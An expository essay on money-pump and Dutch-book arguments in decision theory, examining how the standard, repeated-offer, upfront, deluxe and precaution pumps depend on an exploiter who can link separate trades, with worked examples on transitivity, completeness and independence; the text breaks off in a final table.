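# What money-pump and Dutch-book arguments need: an exploiter who can link separate trades

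## Preferences, credences and arguments from sure loss

Money-pump and Dutch-book arguments are closely related arguments in decision theory, the study of rational choice and belief under uncertainty. Both start from an agent whose attitudes do not fit together. In a money-pump argument these are preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In a Dutch-book argument they are degrees of belief, such as thinking rain 60 per cent likely and dry weather 60 per cent likely too. The agent finds each trade or bet in a set acceptable, but together they leave it certainly worse off. Philosophers conclude from this that such attitudes are irrational. They have used money pumps to defend the standard theory of rational preference, and Dutch books to defend the view that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

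### The dean's three contracts

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955) contains the first published money pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells roughly as follows. A professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference between them is enough to outweigh rank.

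The dean knows all this. He swaps the professor's A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The professor now has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and nothing in his preferences prevents the dean from repeating the trades.

In the original 1955 example, a cynical department head charges the victim, Mr. S., $25 for each swap between jobs. Davidson and his co-authors give a different argument first. They propose that a rational choice is one that selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because whichever job he takes, he would rather have had another. This argument requires only that all three jobs be open to him at one moment, without bribes or a sequence of swaps. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and his co-authors meant to show anything about paying for what one could have kept. The later literature nevertheless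 took up the bribes, and an argument now counts as a money-pump argument if it shows that an otherwise rational agent with the suspect preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what offers were coming.

### Preferences and the axioms

An agent here is anything that has preferences and makes choices. Davidson and colleagues mention firms, families and countries as well as individuals. An agent has preferences over prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery ticket is a prospect, and so is a job the agent is certain to get, as a limiting case.

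We can define preference and indifference in terms of liking one prospect at least as much as another. An agent prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y but not Y at least as much as X. If it likes each at least as much as the other, it is indifferent. If it likes neither at least as much as the other, it has a preferential gap, meaning that it cannot rank the two, even as equals. A stock example is Sartre's young man, who is torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country.

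Preferential gaps and indifference can look the same to an observer, because in both cases the agent might choose either option. Gustafsson distinguishes them using a "souring" of a prospect, a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and the same in all others. For example, the full professorship minus $20 is a souring of the full professorship, provided the professor cares about money. If an agent is indifferent between two prospects, any souring of one makes the agent prefer the other. A preferential gap remains after at least some sourings, so a slightly longer train journey to the front would not decide the young man's choice.

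Sourings also explain why the professor pays at all. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y would still prefer X with some cost attached, perhaps a tiny one. Without that assumption, an agent could keep its circular preferences and refuse ever to pay for a swap.

Money pumps are supposed to defend expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks prospects by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of a congressman, Wright, whose education bill denies money to school districts that practise racial discrimination. The bill has one chance in three of passing with that clause and is practically certain to pass without it. Wright likes the full bill best, the weakened bill next and defeat least, but this ranking alone does not determine whether he should keep the clause. If the full bill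 has utility 1 and defeat has utility 0, holding out for the full bill has an expected utility of one third, and Wright should settle for the weakened bill if its utility is higher than that.

For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, expected utility theory follows from four axioms. Preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. They satisfy independence if an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers any lottery with some chance of X to the same lottery with Y in place of X. They are continuous if, whenever the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, X mixed with a small enough chance of Z is still better than Y, and Z mixed with a small enough chance of X is still worse than Y. The professor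 violates transitivity. Sartre's young man violates completeness, but whether anyone can pump him for it is much less obvious.

### Credences and two bets on the weather

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 when it obeys the laws of probability. It is usually measured through betting. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the assumption that an agent has credence *p* in a statement if it values at exactly *p* a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The agent must be equally ready to buy or sell the bet at that price. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies imagines a psychologist who makes her subject name his price before she tells him which side of the bet he will take. He would name a low price if he knew he was buying and a high one if he knew he was selling. Since he doesn't know, he does best to name the price he thinks the bet is worth.

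Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. To the agent, a bet that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.60, and so is a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells it both bets for 1.20. Exactly one of them will pay 1, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
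| Bet on no rain, bought for 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Both together | −0.20 | −0.20 |

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's prices, and his weather forecast can be no better than the agent's. If the credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, he would have bought the two bets from the agent for 0.80 and collected 1 the next day.

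The agent's credences are faulty because they add up to 1.2. By the laws of probability, no credence is negative, a logical truth gets credence 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Since it must either rain or not, and cannot do both, the credences in rain and no rain must sum to 1. The Dutch book theorem generalises the example: if betting prices break these laws, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument equally needs a converse theorem: roughly, if the prices obey the laws, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss, at least when the set is finite. Without the converse, Hájek points out, the argument would be like warning people that they will eventually die if they break a certain rule, when those who keep the rule will die too.

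### Choosing with the next choice in view

The two weather bets can be traded at the same time, but the dean's swaps have to happen one after another, which gives the professor a chance to think ahead.

Suppose the professor already holds contract C, the assistant professorship, and knows the dean's plan. The dean will first offer to swap C for B at no charge. If the professor accepts, the dean will offer to swap B for A if he pays $20. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices and chance events an agent may meet, in order, and each point of choice is a node. The professor's tree has two nodes and no chance events. If he refuses at the first node, he keeps C. If he accepts at the first and refuses at the second, he has B. If he accepts at both, he has A and has paid $20.

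A professor who treats each offer as if it were his only choice accepts both. He starts with contract C and trades it for B, which he prefers. He then trades B for A at a cost of $20, because he prefers A less $20 to B. He ends up with A less $20, which he likes less than C.

Backward induction means choosing now in light of what one predicts one would choose later, working from the end of the tree. The professor predicts that at the second node he would pay the $20 to take A. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave him with A less $20, and he prefers C to that, so he refuses. If the dean restores his original first swap, so that the professor starts with A and can exchange it for C, the same reasoning leads the professor to make that exchange and stop, with a job he prefers to the one he started with. Foresight defeats the dean's simple circle, although Gustafsson and others have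 designed sequences of offers that work against agents who use it.

The method assumes that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. It also assumes that the professor knows the second offer will follow the first. If he thinks the swap of C for B is the last trade he will be offered, he has no reason to turn it down.

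### Where the arguments come from

Dutch-book arguments are older than money-pump arguments. Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, partly against John Maynard Keynes, who held that people can perceive logical relations of probability between statements. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any. He proposed to measure belief by the odds a person would accept, and remarked in passing that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have a book made against them. Philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show by this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes.

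Ramsey died in 1930, aged 26, and the paper came out the following year. Bruno de Finetti, working independently in Italy, had already published much the same theory in 1930. He called degrees of belief "coherent" if they are safe from a Dutch book. He also took the betting method quite literally. According to Gillies, he had his students post odds on Italian football matches and let the porter take part, and the porter nearly always did best.

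Davidson and his co-authors published the story of Mr. S. in 1955 and thanked Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation for it. In the same year, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently published proofs of the converse theorem. Lehman's paper also uses the phrase "dutch book", which he reports as bookmakers' slang. Nobody seems to know why bookmakers called it Dutch. The term "money pump" followed in 1965.

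### What joins the trades

The professor considers each of the dean's swaps good on its own, and the agent considers each of the weather bets good on its own. The loss appears only when the trades are added up. Whether they can be added up isn't in question in the dean's case, because one dean makes all the offers, one professor accepts them and pays every $20, and the contract he receives in one swap is the contract he gives up in the next.

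Suppose instead that three professors with identical tastes, at three universities, each make one of the swaps. Each has paid $20 for a job he prefers to the one he had. Together they are $60 poorer, but none of them has paid for something he could have kept for free. Similarly, suppose the bookmaker sells the bet on rain to someone with credence 0.6 in rain, and the bet on dry weather to a neighbour with credence 0.6 in dry weather. The bookmaker still makes a certain 0.20, but one customer will win 0.40 and the other will lose 0.60. The customers disagree about the weather, but neither need have made a mistake. Even with a single customer, concluding that two bets are acceptable together because each is acceptable alone requires a further assumption, which philosophers call the package principle.

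Davidson and colleagues saw a version of this difficulty in their own example. Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, and each may come from a ranking that he holds only at that moment and that is perfectly rational while it lasts. They concede that if a preference is just a particular choice, no one could ever prove how a man ranks more than two alternatives. They therefore treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, with choices as evidence for them, and withdraw the charge of irrationality if Mr. S. turns out to have changed his mind along the way. This answer is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on whether his choices reflect the same lasting preferences, which no single choice reveals.

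Trades are linked when what the agent gains or pays in one carries over to the next and the same agent bears the losses. An exploiter is a trader who offers a series of deals to profit without risk, while knowing nothing relevant that the agent doesn't know. The linkage premise is that the choices an argument compares can be turned into linked trades. In the story, the dean makes this premise true by choosing the offers and their order. Few people deal with someone who can do this, so how relevant the arguments are to them depends on which of the formal results need the premise and whether anything other than an exploiter can make it true.

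## What an exploiter must be able to do

The control the dean needs depends on which money pump he uses. Decision theorists have designed several for agents with circular preferences, mostly because an agent who thinks ahead can escape the simplest one. In the versions below, the professor starts with contract A, the full professorship, and A⁻ is the same contract less $20. The professor prefers A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to both A and A⁻. These preferences don't change while he deals with the dean.

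### The standard pump

In the standard pump, the dean makes up to three offers, and a refusal ends the dealings. He offers C in exchange for A at node 1, B in exchange for C at node 2, and A⁻ in exchange for B at node 3, so only the last swap costs money.

A professor who takes each offer as it comes accepts all three and ends with A⁻. One who uses backward induction makes the free first swap and stops at C, because he predicts that swapping C for B would lead him to A⁻.

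The dean gains nothing by adding contracts to the circle or repeating it. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, proves that an agent who uses backward induction always stops before completing the first lap. The professor can be sure of keeping A by refusing at node 1, so he accepts only if he correctly predicts that he will end up with something he prefers to A.

A plan made at the start does not replace this kind of prediction. Gustafsson considers a "naive" chooser, who picks an acceptable outcome from all those available and sets out towards it without asking whether he will stick to the plan. Someone with circular preferences needs a special rule to pick anything, since he always prefers something else. One such rule excludes an option only if he prefers some other available option both to it and to everything he ranks below it. This excludes A⁻, because he prefers A both to A⁻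 and to B, the only thing he ranks below A⁻. The rule allows B, so the naive professor may set out for B and make the first two swaps. At node 3 only B and A⁻ remain, and he pays to get A⁻ because he prefers it to B.

### A dean who repeats his offers

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even against someone who uses backward induction. In this version, the dean repeats any offer the professor refuses, and he makes exactly three offers in all. The table shows the result of accepting or refusing each possible offer if the professor chooses by backward induction afterwards.

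| Offer | Professor holds | Dean offers | Ends with, if he accepts | Ends with, if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | B | A⁻ | A⁻ | B |
| Third | C | B | B | C |
| Third | A | C | C | A |
| Second | C | B | A⁻ | B |
| Second | A | C | B | C |
| First | A | C | A⁻ | B |

In every row the professor prefers what he gets by accepting, so he makes all three swaps and pays $20 for the job he started with. Refusing now leaves him one swap behind instead of securing the contract he holds, and he always prefers to be one swap further round. Rabinowicz shows that this holds for any number of contracts and any number of laps, as long as the total payments are too small to reverse a preference. The dean has to stop at the right moment, however. If the professor expected two offers instead of three, he would end up with B by the same reasoning, and the dean would earn nothing.

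The second row from the bottom, where the professor still holds A when the second offer comes, raises a difficulty. He can get there only by refusing the first offer, which by backward induction is a mistake, and after one mistake he may doubt that he would choose well from then on. Gustafsson shows that such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose the professor predicts that after accepting the first offer he would refuse the other two and end with C, while after refusing it he would accept the other two and end with B. He prefers B to C, so he refuses the first offer, and the dean gets nothing. Given these predictions, accepting the first offer would have been a mistake. He predicts further bad choices only after that mistake, so his predictions are consistent.

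Rabinowicz originally thought that three offers were too few for this to matter, since an agent confident of his own rationality could attribute an early slip to bad luck. Dougherty replies in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that some agents are less confident, and one slip may be enough to raise doubts. An agent who imagines having refused twice in a row may also find it hard to believe that both refusals were isolated accidents.

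### Paying at the first node

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the difficulty by reversing the order of the offers and ending the dealings once the professor accepts one. At node 1 of their Upfront Money Pump, the dean invites the professor to pay $20 and keep A. If he declines, the dean offers to swap B for A at node 2. If he declines again, the dean offers to swap C for A at node 3.

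At node 3 the professor would take C, which he prefers to A. At node 2 his choice is therefore between B now and C later, and he would take B. At node 1 his choice is between A⁻ now and B later, and he prefers A⁻. So he pays $20 and keeps his original contract, to avoid a swap that he predicts he would otherwise choose to make.

Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the sequence of choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such decision problems BI-terminating. This feature lets them argue without assuming that the professor would still expect to choose rationally after making a mistake. Suppose that refusing to pay at node 1 were rational. The professor would then reach node 2 with no reason to doubt his rationality. If refusing B there were also rational, he would reach node 3 without having made a mistake, and he would take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B would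 be a mistake, and at node 2 he would take B. Since he prefers A⁻ to B, refusing to pay at node 1 is also a mistake.

Gustafsson agrees that paying at node 1 is rational given the professor's preferences. The professor could keep A for free only by declining all three offers, and he can't make his later self decline the last two. Gustafsson criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are the reason the professor can't count on himself to keep A.

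The offers of B and C never come, but the professor must believe that both would come if he declined the offers before them. If he thinks the dean is bluffing about C, he predicts that at node 2 he would compare B with A and keep A, so he can decline to pay and lose nothing. If he thinks the dean is bluffing only about B, he predicts that declining to pay will bring him C, which he prefers to A⁻. In both cases he keeps his $20. If he is unsure about the later offers, his choice depends on how he ranks gambles between the contracts, which his circular ranking of the contracts doesn't determine.

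The professor must also believe that paying will stop the offers. If the dean would take the $20 and still offer B and C, the professor would end up with B less $20 if he paid and B if he didn't, so he would not pay. The dean must also prevent him from leaving at the start. If the professor could leave then, keeping A and hearing no more offers, he would get A by leaving, A⁻ by paying, or B by staying without paying. He prefers A to both of the others, so he would leave. The same free exit at the start would save him from the dean who repeats his offers. Rabinowicz quotes a similar observation by Brian Skyrms about persistent bookmakers: "Deciding not to bet ever is not an option."

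The exploiter may need enormous credibility. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the upfront pump to take more than a million dollars from an agent whose preferences between neighbouring options in the circle hold even when the preferred option costs a cent more. The last possible offer is C less one cent, the one before it is B less two cents, the one before that is A less three cents, and so on back to the first offer, A less $1,000,000.02, which the agent accepts. The price changes by a cent at each step, so the exploiter plans 100,000,002 offers but makes only the first. An agent who doubted that the exploiter would ever reach the cheap offers at the end would have no reason to pay.

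Two related decision trees leave an agent with circular preferences worse off than he could have been, without clearly making anyone richer. In the first, from Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), the professor can swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A with a bonus. He dislikes each swap, including the last if the bonus is small, so he refuses the first and forgoes the bonus. In the second, by John Cantwell, the professor can choose any of the three contracts for free, and the dean then offers him one swap for a small fee. Whichever contract he chooses, he would pay to swap it for another, so he ends up paying for a contract he could have had for free. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz think Cantwell's tree is unsuitable as a scheme for exploiting anyone, because the professor may still end up better off than he started.

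### Taking the conditions away

Between them the three pumps rely on six conditions:

1. What the agent receives in one trade, it can hand over in the next.
2. The payments come out of one purse, and the agent cares what is in it.
3. The offers come in an order, and the exploiter decides what follows an acceptance or a refusal.
4. The agent knows the whole plan.
5. The exploiter knows nothing relevant that the agent does not.
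6. At each node the agent chooses by looking only at what it can still reach.

The list includes powers the dean needs, facts about the professor, and one restriction on the dean. In no pump does the dean need all of them to take the professor's money, and some matter only for whether the professor's loss counts against his preferences.

Suppose a signed contract binds the professor for a year, so he cannot exchange that job for another. In the standard pump, and in the one with repeated offers, he exchanges A for C, which he prefers, and keeps it. The upfront pump still works, because it requires only that he can exchange A at every node, and he holds A throughout. Anything he accepts in that pump is final anyway, so binding contracts would even help the dean convince him that paying ends the matter.

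If the university refunds the $20 and the professor doesn't care about the university's money, A⁻ is no worse for him than A, and no pump costs him anything. People who share money, by contrast, can be pumped even when nobody's preferences are at fault. Rabinowicz describes a married couple who own everything jointly but make decisions separately. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader lets her exchange x for y, lets him exchange y for z, and lets her exchange z for x, charging a little each time. They end up with x again and less money, although neither has circular preferences and both may have foreseen the result. Rabinowicz concludes that couples would do well to coordinate, but that rationality does not require it of either spouse. He thinks much the same about one person at different times.

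The order of the offers matters because it keeps the professor from comparing A and A⁻ directly when he pays. If the dean laid A, A⁻, B and C on the desk together and asked him to pick one, he might not know which to choose, since he prefers some other option to each of them. But he would have no reason to pick A⁻ when he could have A. The standard pump needs only a fixed sequence of offers, which the professor can leave by refusing. The pump with repeated offers needs a dean who reacts to each answer, and the upfront pump needs one who keeps making offers after a refusal and stops after a payment.

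Knowing the plan helps the professor in one money pump and harms him in another. The table shows where he ends up in two cases, first if he treats each offer as his only choice, and then if he knows the plan and uses backward induction.

| Money pump | Treats each offer as his only choice | Uses backward induction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A⁻ | C |
| Repeated offers | A⁻ | A⁻ |
| Upfront | C | A⁻ |

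The upfront pump fails against a short-sighted professor, who declines to pay $20 for nothing, declines B because he prefers A, and accepts C. The dean therefore has to announce his plan if he uses the upfront pump, but should keep it to himself if he uses the standard one. Unless the dean repeats his offers, he needs to know how the professor deliberates as well as what the professor prefers.

The professor knows these things about himself too, so the dean has no unfair advantage in knowing them. The dean is not allowed extra information because, although it would make it easier for him to make money, his success would no longer be evidence against the professor's preferences. Suppose the dean knows that the university is about to cut assistant professors' pay, and he charges $20 to swap someone's contract for C. A person with perfectly orderly preferences could fall for that. As Rabinowicz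 puts it, there is no mystery in losing to an opponent who knows more than we do. *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* accordingly describes the exploiter as "a clever bookie who doesn't know more than the agent himself". For the same reason, the professor's loss in the standard pump is not evidence against his preferences if he loses only because he was never told what was coming.

### Offers that don't depend on the answers

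Dougherty's "deluxe" money pump needs neither an exploiter who reacts to refusals nor backward induction. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with a pint of each. An ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, announces three offers: strawberry for vanilla plus a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Because Jones already has all three flavors, she can accept each offer whether or not she accepts the others, so Mr Whippee can keep to a fixed timetable.

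The table shows how many pints of vanilla (V), strawberry (S) and chocolate (C) she ends up with, depending on how she responds to the first offer.

| Her later choices | If she accepts the first offer | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1V, 1S, 1C, less the fee | 2V, 0S, 1C |
| Accepts the second, refuses the third | 0V, 1S, 2C, less the fee | 1V, 0S, 2C |
| Refuses the second, accepts the third | 1V, 2S, 0C, less the fee | 2V, 1S, 0C |
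| Refuses both | 0V, 2S, 1C, less the fee | 1V, 1S, 1C |

In each row, accepting the first offer gives her one more pint of strawberry and one less of vanilla, for a fee she thinks worth paying. So she should accept the offer, whatever she expects to do later. The same reasoning applies to the other two offers, so she accepts all three and ends with the pints she started with, minus the fee. Jones does not have to predict her later choices, so doubts about her future rationality don't affect this argument as they do backward induction.

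This method works against fewer people. The goods have to come in units, and Jones must prefer strawberry to vanilla however much of each she already has. Dougherty admits that it would fail against someone whose preferences are circular for single pints but orderly once she has two or more. It would also fail against the professor, who can't hold three full-time jobs and swap one of them.

Jones's choices must also not influence one another. If accepting the first offer would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right. Both give her the same three pints, but she pays the fee only in the top left, so she should refuse. Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that her preferences stay fixed and that she chooses only on the basis of them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because a bad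 choice now might damage her later rationality and lead her to perversely turn down trades because she prefers them. This objection seems weaker than the one against repeated offers, since it requires Jones to act against her preferences, while the professor can escape the persistent dean just by doubting himself.

Mr Whippee need not be greedy, either. Dougherty suggests imagining him as a kindly old man who wants people to have the ice cream they like and charges only a token fee, but Jones still loses just as much.

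### An agent who remembers what he could have kept

The remaining condition, Decision-Tree Separability, is that the agent considers only what he can still reach. Suppose the professor gives it up and accepts any swap he likes on its own, unless it would leave him with a soured version of something he could have kept. In the standard pump he swaps A for C and C for B, then refuses A⁻, because he remembers that he could have kept A without paying. The dean who repeats his offers also fails to exploit him. In the upfront pump the professor declines to pay, declines B and takes C.

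His preferences are still circular, but no sequence of swaps between sure outcomes can make him pay for something he could have kept for free, because the rule forbids the swap that would lead to this. He avoids the loss because his choice between B and A⁻ depends on his history. He would pay for A⁻ if he had started with B, but not if he had started with A. Rabinowicz discusses a different way of giving up the condition, in which a "resolute" agent picks a plan and sticks to it.

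Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden proved a much more general result in 2001. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement of "maximal opportunism", roughly that the agent lets no available gain go by. Without the second requirement, an agent could avoid every pump by never trading. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

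Cubitt and Sugden recover consistency by adding two conditions to maximal opportunism. Together, the three conditions imply that the agent chooses as if from a single ranking of the options and obeys the sure-thing principle, a relative of the independence axiom. This principle says that if two options have the same result in some event, the choice between them does not depend on what that result is.

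These additions differ from the linkage premise. A money pump is a series of linked trades, so a definition of invulnerability to money pumps already assumes linkage, yet Cubitt and Sugden's inconsistent agent is still safe. At least one of the added conditions must therefore demand something that neither the threat of being pumped nor the wish not to miss any gain can enforce. For example, to infer a single ranking from the safety of the professor with a good memory, we would have to require him to choose between B and A⁻ in the same way whatever he held before. The dean has no series of offers that would punish him for violating this requirement.

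## Which links each axiom's money pump needs

The professor violates only transitivity, and in the most conspicuous way. An agent can also violate the axioms of expected utility theory by being unable to rank two options, being indifferent in the wrong places, or ranking gambles inconsistently. Gustafsson gives an argument for each of the four axioms. His argument for completeness assumes none of the others. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the argument for continuity assumes all three. If the argument for completeness fails, the other three rely on an axiom he has not established.

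Every argument assumes that the decision tree Gustafsson describes is possible. He calls this a substantial assumption, because some outcomes might not be able to occur in the order a tree requires. For the first three axioms, this assumption includes the linkage premise, but the links differ between trees.

### Completeness

Suppose a shopper has an apple and has a preferential gap between it and an orange. She prefers neither fruit to the other, and would still prefer neither if one of them cost her a cent or two. She does prefer having the apple to having the same apple and one cent less.

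A fruit seller might offer an agent an orange for her apple, and then offer the apple back for the orange and a cent. The agent has no preference against either swap, so she may accept both and pay a cent for the apple she started with, but her preferences don't require her to accept. If she stops after the first swap, the seller has only exchanged one fruit for another. Gustafsson calls a pump like this "non-forcing" and thinks it is an implausible way to exploit anyone.

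He also argues that she should refuse the first swap. Making both swaps is irrational, because she pays for what she could have kept for free. If her preferences and credences are rational, at least one of the two swaps must then be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then she can no longer keep the apple for free, and she doesn't prefer the orange to the apple less a cent. So the first swap is irrational, even if she would have stopped at the orange, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she actually does later.

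This reasoning supports a cautious form of backward induction. Only results that the agent could reach without further irrational choices count. It is irrational to choose one option over a second if some possible result of the first is worse than some possible result of the second, and no possible result of the second is worse than any possible result of the first.

Caution protects the shopper from the two swaps, but Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump exploits that caution. The seller has four offers to make. The shopper keeps the apple until she accepts one, and then the dealings end.

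| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple less 1 cent | Second offer | Accept |
| Second | Apple less 2 cents | Third offer | Either |
| Third | Orange | Fourth offer | Accept |
| Fourth | Orange less 1 cent | Keeps the apple | Either |

At the fourth offer she has no preference between the apple and the orange less a cent, so she might choose either. At the third, refusing might leave her with the orange less a cent and could not get her anything she prefers to the orange, so she would take the orange. At the second, she would be choosing between the apple less 2 cents and the orange, and again might choose either. At the first, refusing might leave her with the apple less 2 cents and could not get her anything she prefers to the apple less 1 cent. So she pays a cent, although she could have kept the apple for free by refusing all four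 offers.

Only the first offer is ever made, as in the Upfront Money Pump of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, where the professor pays to prevent a later swap. But the shopper must believe that each refusal would bring the next offer, through to the fourth. If she thought either the third or the fourth would not come, refusing to pay could not leave her with anything worse than the apple less a cent, and it might leave her with the apple, so she would refuse. If she thought the second would not come, she would be choosing between the apple less a cent and the orange, and nothing would require her to pay. The payments must also come out of one purse, or the apple less 2 cents would be no worse than the apple less 1 cent.

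### Transitivity

Suppose a woman drinks coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar and cares only about the taste. She can't tell one lump from two, or two from three, so she is indifferent between the two options in each pair. She can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle. The Upfront Money Pump fails against them because it works only if the agent would definitely make the last swap.

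Gustafsson has two ways of turning such preferences into a circle, and the first uses sourings. Suppose the woman also prefers to save money and can have one lump for free, two lumps for 1 cent or three lumps for 2 cents. She prefers three lumps for 2 cents to one for free, because the better taste is worth 2 cents to her. She prefers one lump for free to two for 1 cent, because they taste the same to her and one is cheaper. For the same reason, she prefers two lumps for 1 cent to three for 2 cents. An exploiter can use the Upfront Money Pump on these three options, with the same links as before.

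This method assumes that if she is indifferent between two options, she prefers either one to a soured version of the other. Gustafsson concedes that this assumption is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain so if the Boston trip cost a dollar. He replies that this kind of indifference, like a preferential gap, can persist when one option is soured, so a variant of the Precaution Money Pump works against it. For people with this kind of indifference, the argument for transitivity also needs the four linked offers and the cautious form of backward induction.

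His second method uses gambles. Each of three tickets entitles the woman to a coffee that depends on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Ticket 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Ticket 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

Ticket 1 gives her a better coffee than ticket 2 if the ball is red, and one she likes just as much if it is white or blue. So she should prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2. In the same way, she should prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3 because it gives her a better coffee if the ball is blue, and ticket 3 to ticket 1 because it gives her a better coffee if the ball is white. The exploiter can now run the money pump on her with tickets instead of coffees.

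The step from coffees to tickets requires a different kind of link, between her preferences in different events. Mongin (2012) criticizes an earlier version of the method on this ground in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. He imagines a rock climber who doesn't know whether he will be in excellent, mediocre or fair condition next year. The climber can choose Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) or Gran Paradiso (4,061). In excellent condition he would find all three equally dull, and in mediocre condition equally horrendous. He would prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only in fair condition, and even then he would be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the others.

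If the climber's tickets depend on his condition, he prefers one ticket to another in only one of the three comparisons, so his preferences don't form a circle. Tickets that depend on a roulette wheel wouldn't help, because the colour wouldn't settle his condition, which determines his ranking of the climbs. Mongin adds that the agent must give each event a positive probability, and an exploiter can't make her do so by announcing the odds. If the coffee drinker is certain that the ball won't be red, she has no reason to prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but restricted in scope. His objection doesn't affect the method that uses cents.

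Gustafsson also has a more direct pump against someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. She starts with A. The exploiter offers her, in order, A less a small payment, B, a slightly improved C, and plain C. She might take plain C at the last offer, so the cautious choice is to accept the improved C before it. But she prefers B to the improved C, and she prefers A less the payment to B, so she pays at the start. This pump needs four linked offers, like the shopper's, but no gambles. It doesn't work against the coffee drinker, who has only one strict preference.

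### Independence

Let ApC stand for a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The clearest violation of independence is to prefer A to B but BpC to ApC. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. Here A is $1 million, B is the one-in-two chance of $3 million, C is nothing, and *p* is two thirds.

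In the Independence Money Pump, this gambler starts with BpC, a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning her the coin toss. Before the draw, the exploiter invites her to pay $100 to keep the ticket and hear no more offers. If she declines and the ticket wins, he will offer her $1 million in exchange for the coin toss. If it loses, he will make no offer.

She predicts that she would take the million. Declining therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and she prefers her ticket to that even if it costs her $100, so she pays. Whatever happens in the draw and the toss, she ends up $100 poorer than if she had declined both offers.

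The exploiter must make the second offer only after the ticket has won, and it must be for the coin toss the ticket has just won her. If he asked her before the draw to agree to the exchange, he would be offering her ApC for BpC, and she would refuse. She must also expect the second offer, because otherwise she would have no reason to pay for a ticket she already holds.

### The Allais preferences in numbers

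The best-known objection to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who described these four lotteries:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. L1 and L3 are identical in the first two columns, as are L2 and L4. The preference reverses because the last column changes from $1 million in the first pair to nothing in the second, even though both lotteries in a pair have the same outcome in that column.

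The Independence Money Pump does not work against everyone with these preferences, because the preferences don't settle how someone ranks $1 million for certain against a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Gustafsson therefore builds a decision tree that uses both pairs of lotteries. Suppose someone with the Allais preferences has a ticket that will give her L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. The exploiter first invites her to pay $1 to keep the ticket and end the dealings. If she declines, he tosses the coin. He then offers to swap L3 for L4 after heads, or L2 for L1 after tails, for a fee of $2. She would accept either swap if $2 is too little to reverse her preferences.

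| | $5 million | $1 million | $0 | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at the start (half L3, half L2) | 5% | 50% | 45% | $1 |
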